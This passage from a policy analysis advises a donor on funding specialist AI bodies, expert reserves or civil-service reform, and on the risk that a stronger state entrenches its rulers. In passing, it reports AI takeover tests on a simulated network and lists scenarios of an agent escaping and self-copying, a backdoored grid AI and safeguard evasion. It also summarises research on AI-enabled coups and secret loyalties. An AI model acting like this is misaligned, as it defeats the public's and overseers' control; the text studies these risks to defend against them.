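**Dependence on one sponsor.** GDS weakened soon after Maude left, and both American units ended within six weeks of a change of president. Most of the risk of closure therefore comes with elections and reshuffles, and an applicant who assumes the same risk every year will get the timing wrong. The donor should ask who would defend the unit if its sponsor left. Heads of large agencies who depend on its work, and legislators in more than one party, would protect it better than an enthusiastic minister.

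**Skills left behind in agencies.** Eaves and Hartley suggest that 18F's most lasting effect may be the digital skills it spread through government, but they don't measure this. The Universal Credit team shows why these skills matter. A donor can test for them by asking the agency's own staff to make a real change to a live service, such as a new eligibility rule, without the unit's help. If the staff need that help, the agency will lose the capacity when the unit leaves. Skills in agencies are not safe either, since DOGE also eliminated technology teams at the tax agency and the Social Security Administration. But they are harder to remove, because a hostile government has to find and dismiss many teams instead of one.

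**A hostile successor could misuse the unit's access.** Emergencies create pressure for broad access, because engineers can do little until they have permission. A unit can get most of the speed of broad access with less risk if each agency approves access in advance for a named task, the permission expires automatically, and a body outside the unit keeps the logs. The outside logs matter most, given GAO's reported findings on DOGE's missing records.

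These rules would slow an abusive government and leave evidence for courts, but they would not stop leaders who are willing to ignore them. A permanent connection to every agency's data, or a single database combining all of that data, would give such leaders most of what they need on their first day. The donor should refuse to pay for either, even if the present government is trustworthy and the engineers say it would save time.

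## Compare broad reform with specialist AI bodies and reserve staff

The donor with $10 million could spend it on a specialist AI body, a reserve of outside experts who join the government in a crisis, or broad administrative reform. Specialist work looks like the better use where a government still knows too little about what AI systems can do. Reform becomes the better use where a government gets good warnings but can't act on them, and even then the most promising reforms are those the specialists depend on.

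### Three specialist bodies in 2026

The best-known specialist bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Part of the European Commission's budget |
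| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | 20 to 30 in March | 36 in the unit that evaluates models |
| Technical pay | Civil-service salary plus an allowance, up to about £145,000 in 2025 job adverts | Normally no more than $195,200 | EU pay scales |
| Power over AI companies | None: access is voluntary | None: access is voluntary | Can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines |

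AISI is the best-funded agency of its kind, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The extra £120 million was part of a package of AI measures described in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

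In April 2026 AISI published tests of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't prove that Mythos could take over a well-protected company. The tests gave the British government a measurement independent of the company selling the model.

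AI companies use AISI's work too. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI may have found some that the companies chose not to publish.

CAISI does the testing but has limited influence. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed. But in April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

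CAISI also seems to have had little say when the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Its staff had apparently tested the model days earlier, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That could bring CAISI closer to decision-makers, or make it easier for them to suppress findings they dislike.

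The AI Office has legal authority that the other two bodies lack. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 people the week before (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), though it can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

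The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not properly disclosed what they trained their models on, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Australia had no comparable power after the Medicare breach. But a right to test a model is little use without people who can test it well, and nobody has yet combined AISI's money with the AI Office's powers.

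### What $84 million would buy

The figure of $84 million a year that Watney quotes for a fully working CAISI comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank he co-founded, so a donor should count the two as one estimate. It covers everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks CAISI to do on AI readiness:

- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards;
- $13.7 million to run the tests and follow AI progress;
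- $10.2 million to share findings and work with companies and other countries;
- $3.5 million to bring leading researchers into government.

That makes $52 million. The other $32 million covers management, support staff, computing power and contractors. The Institute for Progress assumes a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the donor's $10 million would pay for about 29 people for one year, roughly as many as CAISI has now.

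The estimate could easily be too low. It uses one salary for all staff, which the think tank admits understates the cost of senior technical staff, and it adds only 8 percent of staff costs for computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computers, and estimates that it would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and then $67 million to $155 million a year.

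A smaller version may matter more to the donor. For $26 million a year, about $11 million more than it has now, CAISI could run basic tests and set basic standards, though it would have to drop many of its other tasks. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, while a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law provides $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

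Given these sums, advocacy could be a strong alternative to civil-service reform. Suppose $1 million of policy work raised by five percentage points the chance that CAISI gets $84 million instead of $20 million. The expected gain would be 5 percent of $64 million, or $3.2 million, in the first year alone. The five points are a guess, and more money would not make the White House listen.

The comparison should also count the ordinary benefits of specialist bodies. Whittlestone points out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that a government able to follow AI progress can also spot useful applications and defend itself against foreign threats.

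### Experts on call

Surge capacity means arrangements for bringing outside experts into government within days of a crisis. The fullest American study of it, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), gives four reasons not to rely on permanent staff alone. Keeping hundreds of specialists on staff would cost too much, the people with the most current knowledge mostly work elsewhere, the specialists a government needs will change as threats do, and permanent hiring is often slow and rigid.

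The study describes seven emergencies that could happen within two to five years:

1. A public AI model works out secret details of American spy satellites from unclassified sources.
2. A military AI system raises false alarms and gets around the rule that two people must check them.
3. A foreign state activates a hidden flaw in an AI system that protects the power grid.
4. An AI agent built for spying escapes during a test and copies itself across the internet.
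5. Hackers steal and publish a model that can help design biological weapons.
6. Someone gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
7. An AI agent working on new medicines designs a poison and tries to get it into a reservoir.

AI experts would matter in all seven scenarios, but the researchers chose the scenarios partly for that reason and would not have included, for example, a tenfold rise in unemployment claims. The list is good evidence of what such experts could do, but weak evidence of how often AI emergencies will need them.

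The power-grid case is the most useful for the donor. Operators suspect that their defensive AI is ignoring certain attacks, but they can't switch it off without disrupting the supply. Outside experts could look for the hidden flaw and design a safe way for people to take over. But grid company staff still have to run the system by hand in the meantime, which a reserve of AI researchers can't do.

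Existing American hiring routes are far too slow for such a crisis. Even the faster ones routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Australia's emergency, from OpenAI's email to the parliamentary hearing, lasted 26 days. Each route also has its own obstacle:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and nonprofits lend staff and share the cost, but excludes companies, including the ones that build the most advanced models.
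- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but not to do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A, an exemption from normal hiring rules, allows a wider range of work but no sharing of costs, so the expert may have to accept a large pay cut.

Clearances add more delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take six months to more than a year. Crisis work will often require clearances that only citizens can hold, which excludes many AI researchers in America. Researchers who own shares in an AI company may also have to sell them to avoid a conflict of interest, which is a lot to ask of someone serving for six weeks.

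The study's most ambitious remedy is a national reserve corps whose members would already have clearances and would train together. Agencies could also list the experts they already employ, keep outside specialists on retainer, and get a new legal power to hire from companies. The last two remedies, quicker clearances and better recruiters, are administrative reforms, so even people who start from the need for AI experts end up asking for some general capacity.

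The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has a similar idea. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) proposes a "Tech Force Reserve", a part-time version of the US Tech Force. Engineers would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. Congress would give the Department of War $100 million to cover pay and security clearances for a pilot.

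At the top federal rate of about $250,000 a year, 130 working days cost about $125,000, so the pilot could pay for at most 800 people serving all 130 days. After paying for their clearances, it could probably fund far fewer. Federal pay is still low compared with pay at AI companies, where Mahmood puts the median software engineer's pay above $500,000, but reservists keep their company jobs for the rest of the year.

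The Tech Force Reserve is less clearly meant for emergencies than the reserve corps. Its pilot would help one department adopt AI, and an engineer who improves military software may not be available when a civilian agency is hacked. A donor should ask who could call up the reservists, and for which agencies.

Both schemes also have a weakness that is hard to fix. An AI company will want to keep its best people during a crisis that affects its own models, and those people are poor judges of whether their employer is telling the truth. After the Medicare breach, Australia needed someone to check OpenAI's account independently. A reserve should therefore include many people from universities, nonprofits and rival companies.

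### Good agencies inside weak governments

Research on "pockets of effectiveness", public offices that do much better than the government around them, suggests that a specialist body can work well inside a less capable government, so the donor may not have to fund reform first. In *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), the sociologist Erin McDonnell studied such offices in Ghana, including parts of the central bank and the commercial courts, and compared them with cases elsewhere, such as the salt tax inspectorate in early twentieth-century China.

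The offices McDonnell studied were usually small. They had unusual control over hiring and how they worked, and enough distance from the rest of government to keep their own habits. A few disciplined officials scattered across a ministry would probably give up or conform, but in one office they could expect good work from each other and teach newcomers to do the same.

This supports specialist AI bodies, which are small and can attract people who care about the subject. It also supports hiring a group for one office rather than placing one expert in each of twenty departments. But because McDonnell set out to explain successful offices, her research is better evidence of how they work than of how often attempts to create them succeed. Many of these offices could also largely finish their work themselves, as a court does when it decides a case, while AI testers depend on others to deal with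 the dangers they find.

CAISI fits both halves of this. Transformer reports that people widely regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, so a small team can evidently do good work inside a government with slow hiring and low pay. Yet the White House could dismiss its director and silence it within three months. The evidence from AISI is weaker than it looks, because Britain has a fairly capable government and ministers who have wanted the institute to succeed. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, where Watney works, so a donor should not treat their support for CAISI as independent either.)

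### What specialists need from everyone else

Specialist bodies depend on general capacity in at least four places.

A tester without a security clearance cannot discuss a secret threat with the people who know about it. Watney notes that many of the best researchers cannot use the classified channels between AI companies and the government, because nobody has a quick way to vet those born abroad.

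Agencies can struggle to procure the secure computers needed to test secret or dangerous uses of AI. In 2025 the American military command for the Middle East had to seek help to get 28 advanced AI chips for its classified network, which its chief data officer called a huge increase. Companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. Agencies can also struggle to get access to AI models. According to the Institute for Progress, CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the model's release.

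Enforcement requires someone to follow up when a company ignores a finding. In Brussels, it also requires a willingness to withstand political pressure. President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

In October, AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Governments and companies took sites offline on 22 October while they tried to protect them. A specialist body can warn every ministry about such a flaw within an hour, but the ministries' technicians have to know which of their sites use PHP and be able to repair them.

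Ministers act on warnings as well as technicians, and ministers are much harder for a donor to improve. The officials who decided what to do about Mythos had technical advice available, and faster hiring would not have made them use it.

### How the best next grant changes

The donor's choice depends heavily on whether specialist warning and general administration are complements or substitutes. They are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, as with a smoke alarm and a fire brigade, and substitutes if each can do the other's job.

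Let W be the quality of a government's warning and E the quality of its execution, each from 0 to 1. Suppose $10 million spent on a specialist body raises W by 0.10, while the same money spent on broad reform raises E by only 0.04 because much of it goes to offices with no role in the emergency.

If warning and execution are complements, response quality might be their product, W × E. The table compares two invented governments.

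| | W | E | Response now | After specialist grant | After reform grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable but badly informed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.168 |
| Well informed but clumsy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.192 |

The specialist grant is ten times as valuable as reform in the capable government. Reform is more valuable in the clumsy one, even though it changes E by less than half as much as the specialist grant changes W. With these numbers, reform is better only if W is more than 2.5 times E.

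Now suppose that warning and execution are substitutes, and response quality is their average. Both governments then start at 0.50. A specialist grant raises either one to 0.55 and a reform grant to 0.52, so the specialist grant improves response quality more, however poorly the government executes.

The best grant can also change as the donor gives more. Suppose we use the product again for a third government, with W at 0.5 and E at 0.3. A specialist grant would add 0.03 and a reform grant would add 0.02, so the donor should fund the specialists first. The same is true of the second and third grants, which bring W to 0.8. Another specialist grant would still add 0.03, but a reform grant would now add 0.032, so the fourth grant should go to reform.

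It doesn't matter who paid for the first three. The British government already spends heavily on AISI, so a donor there has more reason to look at execution. In the United States, CAISI's tiny budget suggests that warning is still cheaper to improve.

Real emergencies involve both formulas, the sum and the product. When AISI finds a vulnerability and the company fixes it before release, the public benefits even if the rest of the government works badly. An unemployment office can handle a surge in claims even if no one has tested an AI model. The product better describes the PHP flaws, because the warning was useless to an agency that could not repair its websites. Watney calls this kind of dependence an O-ring phenomenon, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

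The American estimate needs a third factor, the chance that leaders make a sound decision after a warning. If W and E are both 0.6 and this chance is 0.1, response quality is 0.036. Raising W to 0.7 adds only 0.006, and raising E by 0.04 adds about 0.002. Raising the chance of a sound decision from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles response quality to 0.072. A donor who thinks the chance is this low in Washington should consider options beyond CAISI and the civil service, such as technical staff for Congress or independent testers whose findings the White House cannot suppress.

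### What a private donor can pay for

| Use of the money | What a donor can fund | What only a government can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist body | Test methods, outside research, fellowships, policy work on its budget | Lasting salaries, a right to see unreleased models, orders to companies |
| Expert reserve | A list of experts, training, exercises, draft contracts, legal advice | Clearances, appointments, authority during a crisis |
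| Broad reform | Draft rules, pilots, recruiters' training, independent measurement | The decision to change the rules and keep them |

American law generally forbids outsiders from topping up a federal employee's salary for government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is a partial workaround because a donor can fund a nonprofit that lends its staff to an agency. The arrangement should be public, and the donor should have no say in what those staff work on. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which philanthropists could support CAISI's fellowships and partnerships, but it may not pass, and CAISI would still need public money for its core work.

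For now it is easier to fund organisations around CAISI, which already works with a nonprofit, OpenMined, on ways to test AI systems without exposing confidential data. Watney, who favours starting some technical bodies outside government, asks whether two or three such bodies could pursue the same mission by different methods. Their independence would protect the work from a hostile White House. But a private tester has no right to see secret intelligence or a company's records, so it cannot fully replace a government one.

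A reserve has the clearest division of labour. A donor could pay for several hundred experts to agree in advance what they would do, resolve their conflicts of interest and practise together, probably for much less than $10 million. If the government refused them clearances, the reserve could still help with unclassified emergencies such as the Medicare breach, or work for state governments and hospitals.

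A donor who funds broad reform can improve the odds of success by starting with the parts that specialists need soonest. Faster clearances, a tested route for urgent warnings and an accurate list of each agency's software would help AISI or CAISI within a couple of years, while a new promotion system would not. Before choosing, the donor could pay for an exercise in which a specialist body sends several agencies a realistic warning on a Friday evening. The organisers would record when somebody read it, who had the authority to act, and how long the repair took. The specialists need the money more if the warning was vague or wrong, and the agencies need it more if the warning was clear but sat in an inbox until Monday.

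## Check whether a stronger state could entrench its rulers

Some reforms that would help a government through an AI emergency would also help its leaders stay in power after they have lost the right to govern. The danger varies greatly by type of capacity. For example, a database that combines everything the government knows about each citizen is far easier to abuse than a well-staffed audit office.

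### Two kinds of state power

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two meanings of state power. **Despotic power** is what leaders can do without negotiating with groups outside the state. **Infrastructural power**, which interests Fukuyama more, is the ability to carry out decisions across the country. A Chinese emperor could in principle do whatever he liked to any subject, but only if his officials could find that person. A modern democratic leader cannot lawfully kill a critic, but the tax office has a record of where the critic works and can deduct tax from their monthly pay.

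The two dimensions give four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome, Egypt and Persia | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Civil-service reform adds infrastructural power. In a democracy this need not make leaders more despotic, because voters, courts and interest groups can still decide how the state uses that power. The historical evidence is also somewhat reassuring. Mann finds that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend. He also thinks that despotism probably cost Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union some infrastructural power, since neither mobilised its people for the Second World War as fully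 as Britain did.

But he adds that a state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules, so it is more likely to treat individuals and small minorities despotically, even where it is weak against powerful groups. Abuse could therefore begin with a few thousand people while most voters notice nothing. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) warns that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in war, and leaders may well describe a serious AI emergency as a war.

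### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made the best-known attempt to explain when a strong state stays under control. They call the state "Leviathan", as Thomas Hobbes did. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, and a despotic one dominates society. The narrow corridor is the space between them, where a "shackled Leviathan" is strong but an equally strong society holds it in check.

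*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) presents a mathematical model of repeated contests for power between citizens and the elite that controls the state. The elite invests in the state's capacity, and citizens invest in their ability to organise through parties, unions, associations and protest. The side with more capacity is more likely to win each contest, and the winner sets policy. Adding capacity takes less investment once a side has enough of it, so an early lead tends to grow.

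If the elite starts far ahead, citizens give up competing and the state becomes despotic. If citizens start far ahead, the elite builds little state capacity and the state stays weak. If the two are closely matched, each keeps investing to keep up with the other. These states, which Acemoglu and Robinson call inclusive, end up with the most capacity, because an elite that has already won has less reason to build more. Their examples are Prussia for the despotic state, Montenegro for the weak one and Switzerland for the inclusive one.

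The model also predicts that a shock that strengthens the state could move a weak state into the corridor but push a balanced one out of it. If two countries have equally strong societies, the one with the stronger state is more likely to become despotic.

This matters for a grant, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country stays in the corridor as long as its state has at most twice the power of society, and AI adds 3 points to every state's power.

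| | Society | State before AI | State after AI | Upper limit of the corridor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | Stays in |
| Reform of the state only | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 | Becomes despotic |
| Reform of the state, and help for society | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 | Stays in |

A $10 million grant would not move a country this far, but the example gives the donor a reason to spend part of the money on bodies that check the government. It also gives the donor a reason to consider how large the AI shock is likely to be, because a reform that would be safe without AI might not be safe with it.

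The economist Avinash Dixit, a well-known critic of the model, admires the book's sweep. But Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, argues that "state" and "society" each need to be broken into parts, and that Acemoglu and Robinson should address examples that contradict them. The first point matters to a donor because a majority can use the state against a minority, and a well-organised society doesn't prevent that. A state also contains bodies that restrain each other, so grants to the courts and to the police both strengthen "the state" but affect liberty quite differently.

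Deirdre McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson welcome an ever bigger state as long as someone constrains it. She also thinks they confuse necessary conditions with sufficient ones and neglect the influence of ideas. Her point about conditions is a useful warning, because even if every free country has a strong society, strengthening society does not guarantee freedom. The model is best used to ask how each grant would change the balance of power, since nobody can measure where a country's corridor ends.

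### How AI could push a country out on either side

Bullock and colleagues describe how artificial general intelligence could upset this balance in both directions.

AI could make a state more despotic by making it easier to watch people. Police usually look at camera footage only after somebody reports a crime, but an AI model could watch every camera all the time. Governments could then enforce every rule against everyone, even though legislators wrote many rules on the assumption that officials would use some discretion. In 2022, for example, American regulators made Tesla change its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. If governments were as strict with people, almost everyone would be guilty of something, and leaders could choose whom to pursue.

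AI could also change how agencies work internally. In what Bullock and colleagues call a system-level bureaucracy, software decides individual cases with little or no involvement from officials. If such an agency uses a very capable AI without a deliberate plan for spreading control, they expect decision-making power to end up with a handful of people. They think this may be the most important of the risks they list. An organisation can answer for what its AI does, but nobody can punish the AI itself, so when an AI replaces the official who carries out an order, fear of prison or disgrace no longer acts as a restraint.

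AI could also make the state more absent by helping people and organisations escape it. It could design financial structures too complicated for tax officials to follow, create false identities, or produce so much activity that regulators cannot keep up. Companies that run on thousands of AI agents might outcompete slower institutions, including public ones. If a government cannot check what the leading AI companies tell it, as Australia could not after the Medicare breach, some of its power has already passed to them.

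Bullock and colleagues do not say which danger is more likely. Their remedies include technology that protects privacy, methods for understanding how AI systems reach decisions, and agencies that keep human judgement alongside AI. Some reforms help with one danger without worsening the other. For example, hiring technical staff for a regulator makes it harder for a company to mislead the government and adds little to what police know about citizens.

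### The Dutch population register

The Netherlands is the standard example of how bad rulers can misuse good administration. Dutch municipalities had kept continuous population registers since the nineteenth century. Shortly before the Second World War, an official, Jacob Lentz, improved them by introducing a standard card for each person that recorded their religious affiliation. The system served ordinary purposes and was among the best in Europe.

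Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to report to their municipality, and about 160,000 people with Jewish ancestry did so. Refusing was dangerous because officials could compare the answers with records they already had. Lentz's office compiled the registrations and designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. The Dutch police later used address lists to find people for deportation.

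| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population in 1940 | About 140,000 | About 66,000 | About 320,000 |
| Share killed | About 73% | About 40% | About 25% |
| Religion in official records before the occupation | Yes | No | No |
| Main authority | German civilian administration | German military administration | German military in the north, and the French government at Vichy |

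William Seltzer and Margo Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, include the Netherlands among several cases in which population data helped a government to persecute people. But a donor should not credit the register with the whole difference of 33 percentage points between the Netherlands and Belgium. Historians give several other explanations:

- The SS and German police had more freedom under the civilian administration in the Netherlands than under the military in Belgium.
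- The French government at Vichy handed over foreign Jews but became less willing to hand over French citizens when public opinion turned against the deportations.
- Most Jews in Belgium were recent immigrants without citizenship, and many distrusted the authorities enough to hide early.
- More than half of Dutch Jews lived in Amsterdam, in a flat and crowded country with no nearby neutral border.

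The occupiers also created registers where none existed. Belgian municipalities registered Jews on German orders in late 1940, and the Paris police built a card index that they used in the mass arrests of July 1942. Marnix Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, found that survival varied widely between places in the Netherlands although all of them had the same kind of register, which suggests that other factors mattered too. One of his explanations is that the German security police hunted people in hiding more fiercely in some districts. Robert Braun (2016), in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, found that Jews were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near churches of the local religious minority, such as Catholic churches in Protestant areas. This supports the idea that an organised society can protect people even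 under a despotic state.

The register probably made the killing faster and more complete, but nobody can say by how much. It is still a strong argument for careful design, because the Dutch government would have lost almost nothing by leaving religion off the cards, and destroying the records later was far harder. In March 1943, resistance members disguised as policemen blew up part of the Amsterdam registry. By then the Germans had already deported tens of thousands of people. The attack destroyed only about 15 percent of the cards, and the Germans executed twelve of those involved.

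### Officials who can refuse

The occupiers had too few people of their own to run the Netherlands, so they relied on Dutch clerks and policemen. Most rulers also depend on officials and soldiers, who can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused orders or carried them out slowly, and parliament was able to vote the declaration down within hours.

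Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check. The argument has four steps:

1. To seize power illegally, or keep it, a leader needs many people to cooperate.
2. Some of them may refuse, leak the plan or delay, and a leader who expects this may not try.
3. AI systems take over more of the work of soldiers, police and officials.
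4. If those systems obey whoever is in charge, the leader needs far fewer people to agree.

They fear that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a system that everyone else trusts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The heads of AI companies could do any of this, and so could presidents and generals.

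Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If the commanders are replaced by ten copies of one AI system with the same 20 percent chance of refusing, the copies all behave alike, so the chance that all ten obey is 80 percent. The true gap is smaller because real commanders watch each other, so their decisions are not independent.

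Replacing officers with AI systems could also help protect democracy. If developers train a system to reliably refuse unlawful orders, every copy will refuse them, including copies that replace officers who would have obeyed. AI systems also leave records that auditors can search. But a leader who can change the system's instructions can change every copy at once, so control over those instructions matters more than how the system behaves when the government buys it.

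This danger is still mostly a forecast, because today's agencies need people for almost everything, but it already affects the choice of reforms. A grant that helps an agency hire able, independent staff may strengthen the check on leaders, while one that automates decisions weakens it. But automation was also the best way to handle a tenfold rise in unemployment claims. An agency can automate and still keep the check on leaders if software can approve a payment by itself but only a person can stop one.

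### Schedule Policy/Career

The United States is weakening the protection of some officials who might refuse. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revived Schedule F, a plan from his first term, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule in February 2026. The rule covers career jobs that the government considers policy-making or policy-advocating, and the office expected it to include about 50,000 jobs, roughly 2 percent of federal civilian staff.

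Before dismissing an official, an agency normally has to give her notice, evidence and a chance to reply, and she can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Officials in the new category lose those procedures and that appeal. If they report wrongdoing, their own agencies, rather than the independent Office of Special Counsel, become responsible for protecting them. The rule moves no jobs into the category until the president issues a further order.

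Unions have challenged the policy in court, arguing that Congress meant the exception for political appointees and that career staff cannot lose protections they have already earned. The government replies that the law lets the president exempt policy-making jobs. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Slaughter* may help the government, though that case concerned the heads of an agency rather than its staff. A donor should check the status of the litigation before funding a project that depends on either outcome.

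Supporters of the rule argue that voters elect a president to change policy but cannot remove a career official who quietly delays the changes. Dismissing even a poor performer can take many months, so managers often don't try. Supporters also point out that the president's order requires officials to carry out his administration's policies faithfully, not to support him politically, and that hiring remains based on merit.

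The argument is persuasive for lawful policies that an official dislikes. It is much weaker for orders that may be unlawful, because an official who refuses one must now rely on the agency that gave it. The ban on political dismissals also protects officials less if nobody outside the agency enforces it. The post offices of the 1880s improved largely because the Pendleton Act protected their staff from such dismissals. Reformers could speed up dismissals for bad work and still keep a fast outside appeal for people who say they were fired for refusing to break the law. A donor who wants more flexible personnel rules should support only versions that include this appeal.

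### Forethought's proposals

Job protection will matter less as AI replaces the officials it protects. Forethought, which published *AI-Enabled Coups*, has since proposed other checks in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. It considers this risk about as important as the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own, and thinks far fewer people work on it. Its proposals mainly concern the military, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where companies and legislatures see little of what governments do.

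Congress would write limits on autonomous weapons into law, because only a Defense Department directive governs them now. Any administration can withdraw that directive. The limits could cap how much automated force one person commands, or require several people to approve its use. AI systems in government would also have to follow the law rather than simply obey instructions. Forethought admits that somebody still has to work out which laws these systems must follow and how they should judge whether they are about to break one.

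**Oversight.** Agencies would keep full logs of their AI use and treat them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. Whistleblowers in national security could speak to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit AI used in secret work. Lawmakers and judges would get training, technical staff and AI tools of their own.

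**Design.** Developers would specify how models should behave in government, including that they should refuse to help with coups. Researchers would build tests of whether models act lawfully and resist pressure.

**Civil society.** Watchdogs would track government purchases of AI and request the records. Researchers at AI companies could agree in advance which uses they will refuse to support.

Forethought thinks several of these ideas are realistic because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and members can attach provisions to them. It is less sure how much civil society can do, particularly in classified work. It accepts that some rules will slow the adoption of AI and prefers those that reduce capability only slightly.

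Many of the oversight proposals build state capacity by funding auditors, legislative staff and courts instead of ministries, which also makes the state harder for one person to control. A donor who likes general reform but fears entrenchment could fund these proposals first.

### Which capacities are easiest to abuse

Three questions help to rank these capacities. Could a few people use one without much help? Could they aim it at named individuals? Would anyone outside the government find out in time to object?

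| Capacity | Use in an AI emergency | Likely abuse | Ease of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged personal data | Finding people who need help or a warning | Listing opponents or members of a minority | Very high: a few staff can do it secretly |
| Policing | Arresting attackers, guarding power stations | Arresting critics, breaking up protests | High, though it still needs many officers |
| Benefit payments | Paying people who lose their jobs | Cutting off critics, rewarding supporters | Medium: victims notice quickly |
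| Audit | Finding insecure systems and false claims | Investigating only the opposition | Low to medium |
| Legislative staff | Checking what ministers and companies say | Partisan investigations | Low: each party has its own staff |
| Courts | Ruling quickly on emergency powers | Approving persecution | Low while independent, high once captured |

The ratings are judgements that assume a country has working elections, and they can change quickly. A few months before Hungary's 2018 election, the state audit office, led by a former governing-party member of parliament, heavily penalised the opposition party Jobbik over its funding. Before paying for more auditors, a donor should find out who can appoint and dismiss the head of the audit office.

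If AI takes many people's jobs, a ruler's control over benefit payments could become more dangerous. A ruler who can stop payments that half the population lives on has more power than one who can stop unemployment benefits for 4 percent. Clear legal entitlements to the payments would then matter as much as fast software for delivering them.

### Rulers can capture weak states too

Defenders of reform can reasonably reply that keeping government incompetent does not protect anyone from its rulers. Weak states suffer many coups, and armed groups or rich businesses often control parts of them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, democracy does not arise easily in either weak or despotic states.

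Some rulers weaken the state on purpose. Under President Jacob Zuma, South Africa's respected tax authority lost experienced staff and broke up units that investigated smuggling and large taxpayers. In 2018 an official inquiry led by the retired judge Robert Nugent found a massive failure of integrity and governance there, and criticised the consulting firm Bain for its role in the restructuring. A strong, independent tax authority had been an obstacle to people who wanted to exploit the state. The agencies that DOGE cut also had to give it access to their data, so an administration can reduce some capacities while gaining control of others.

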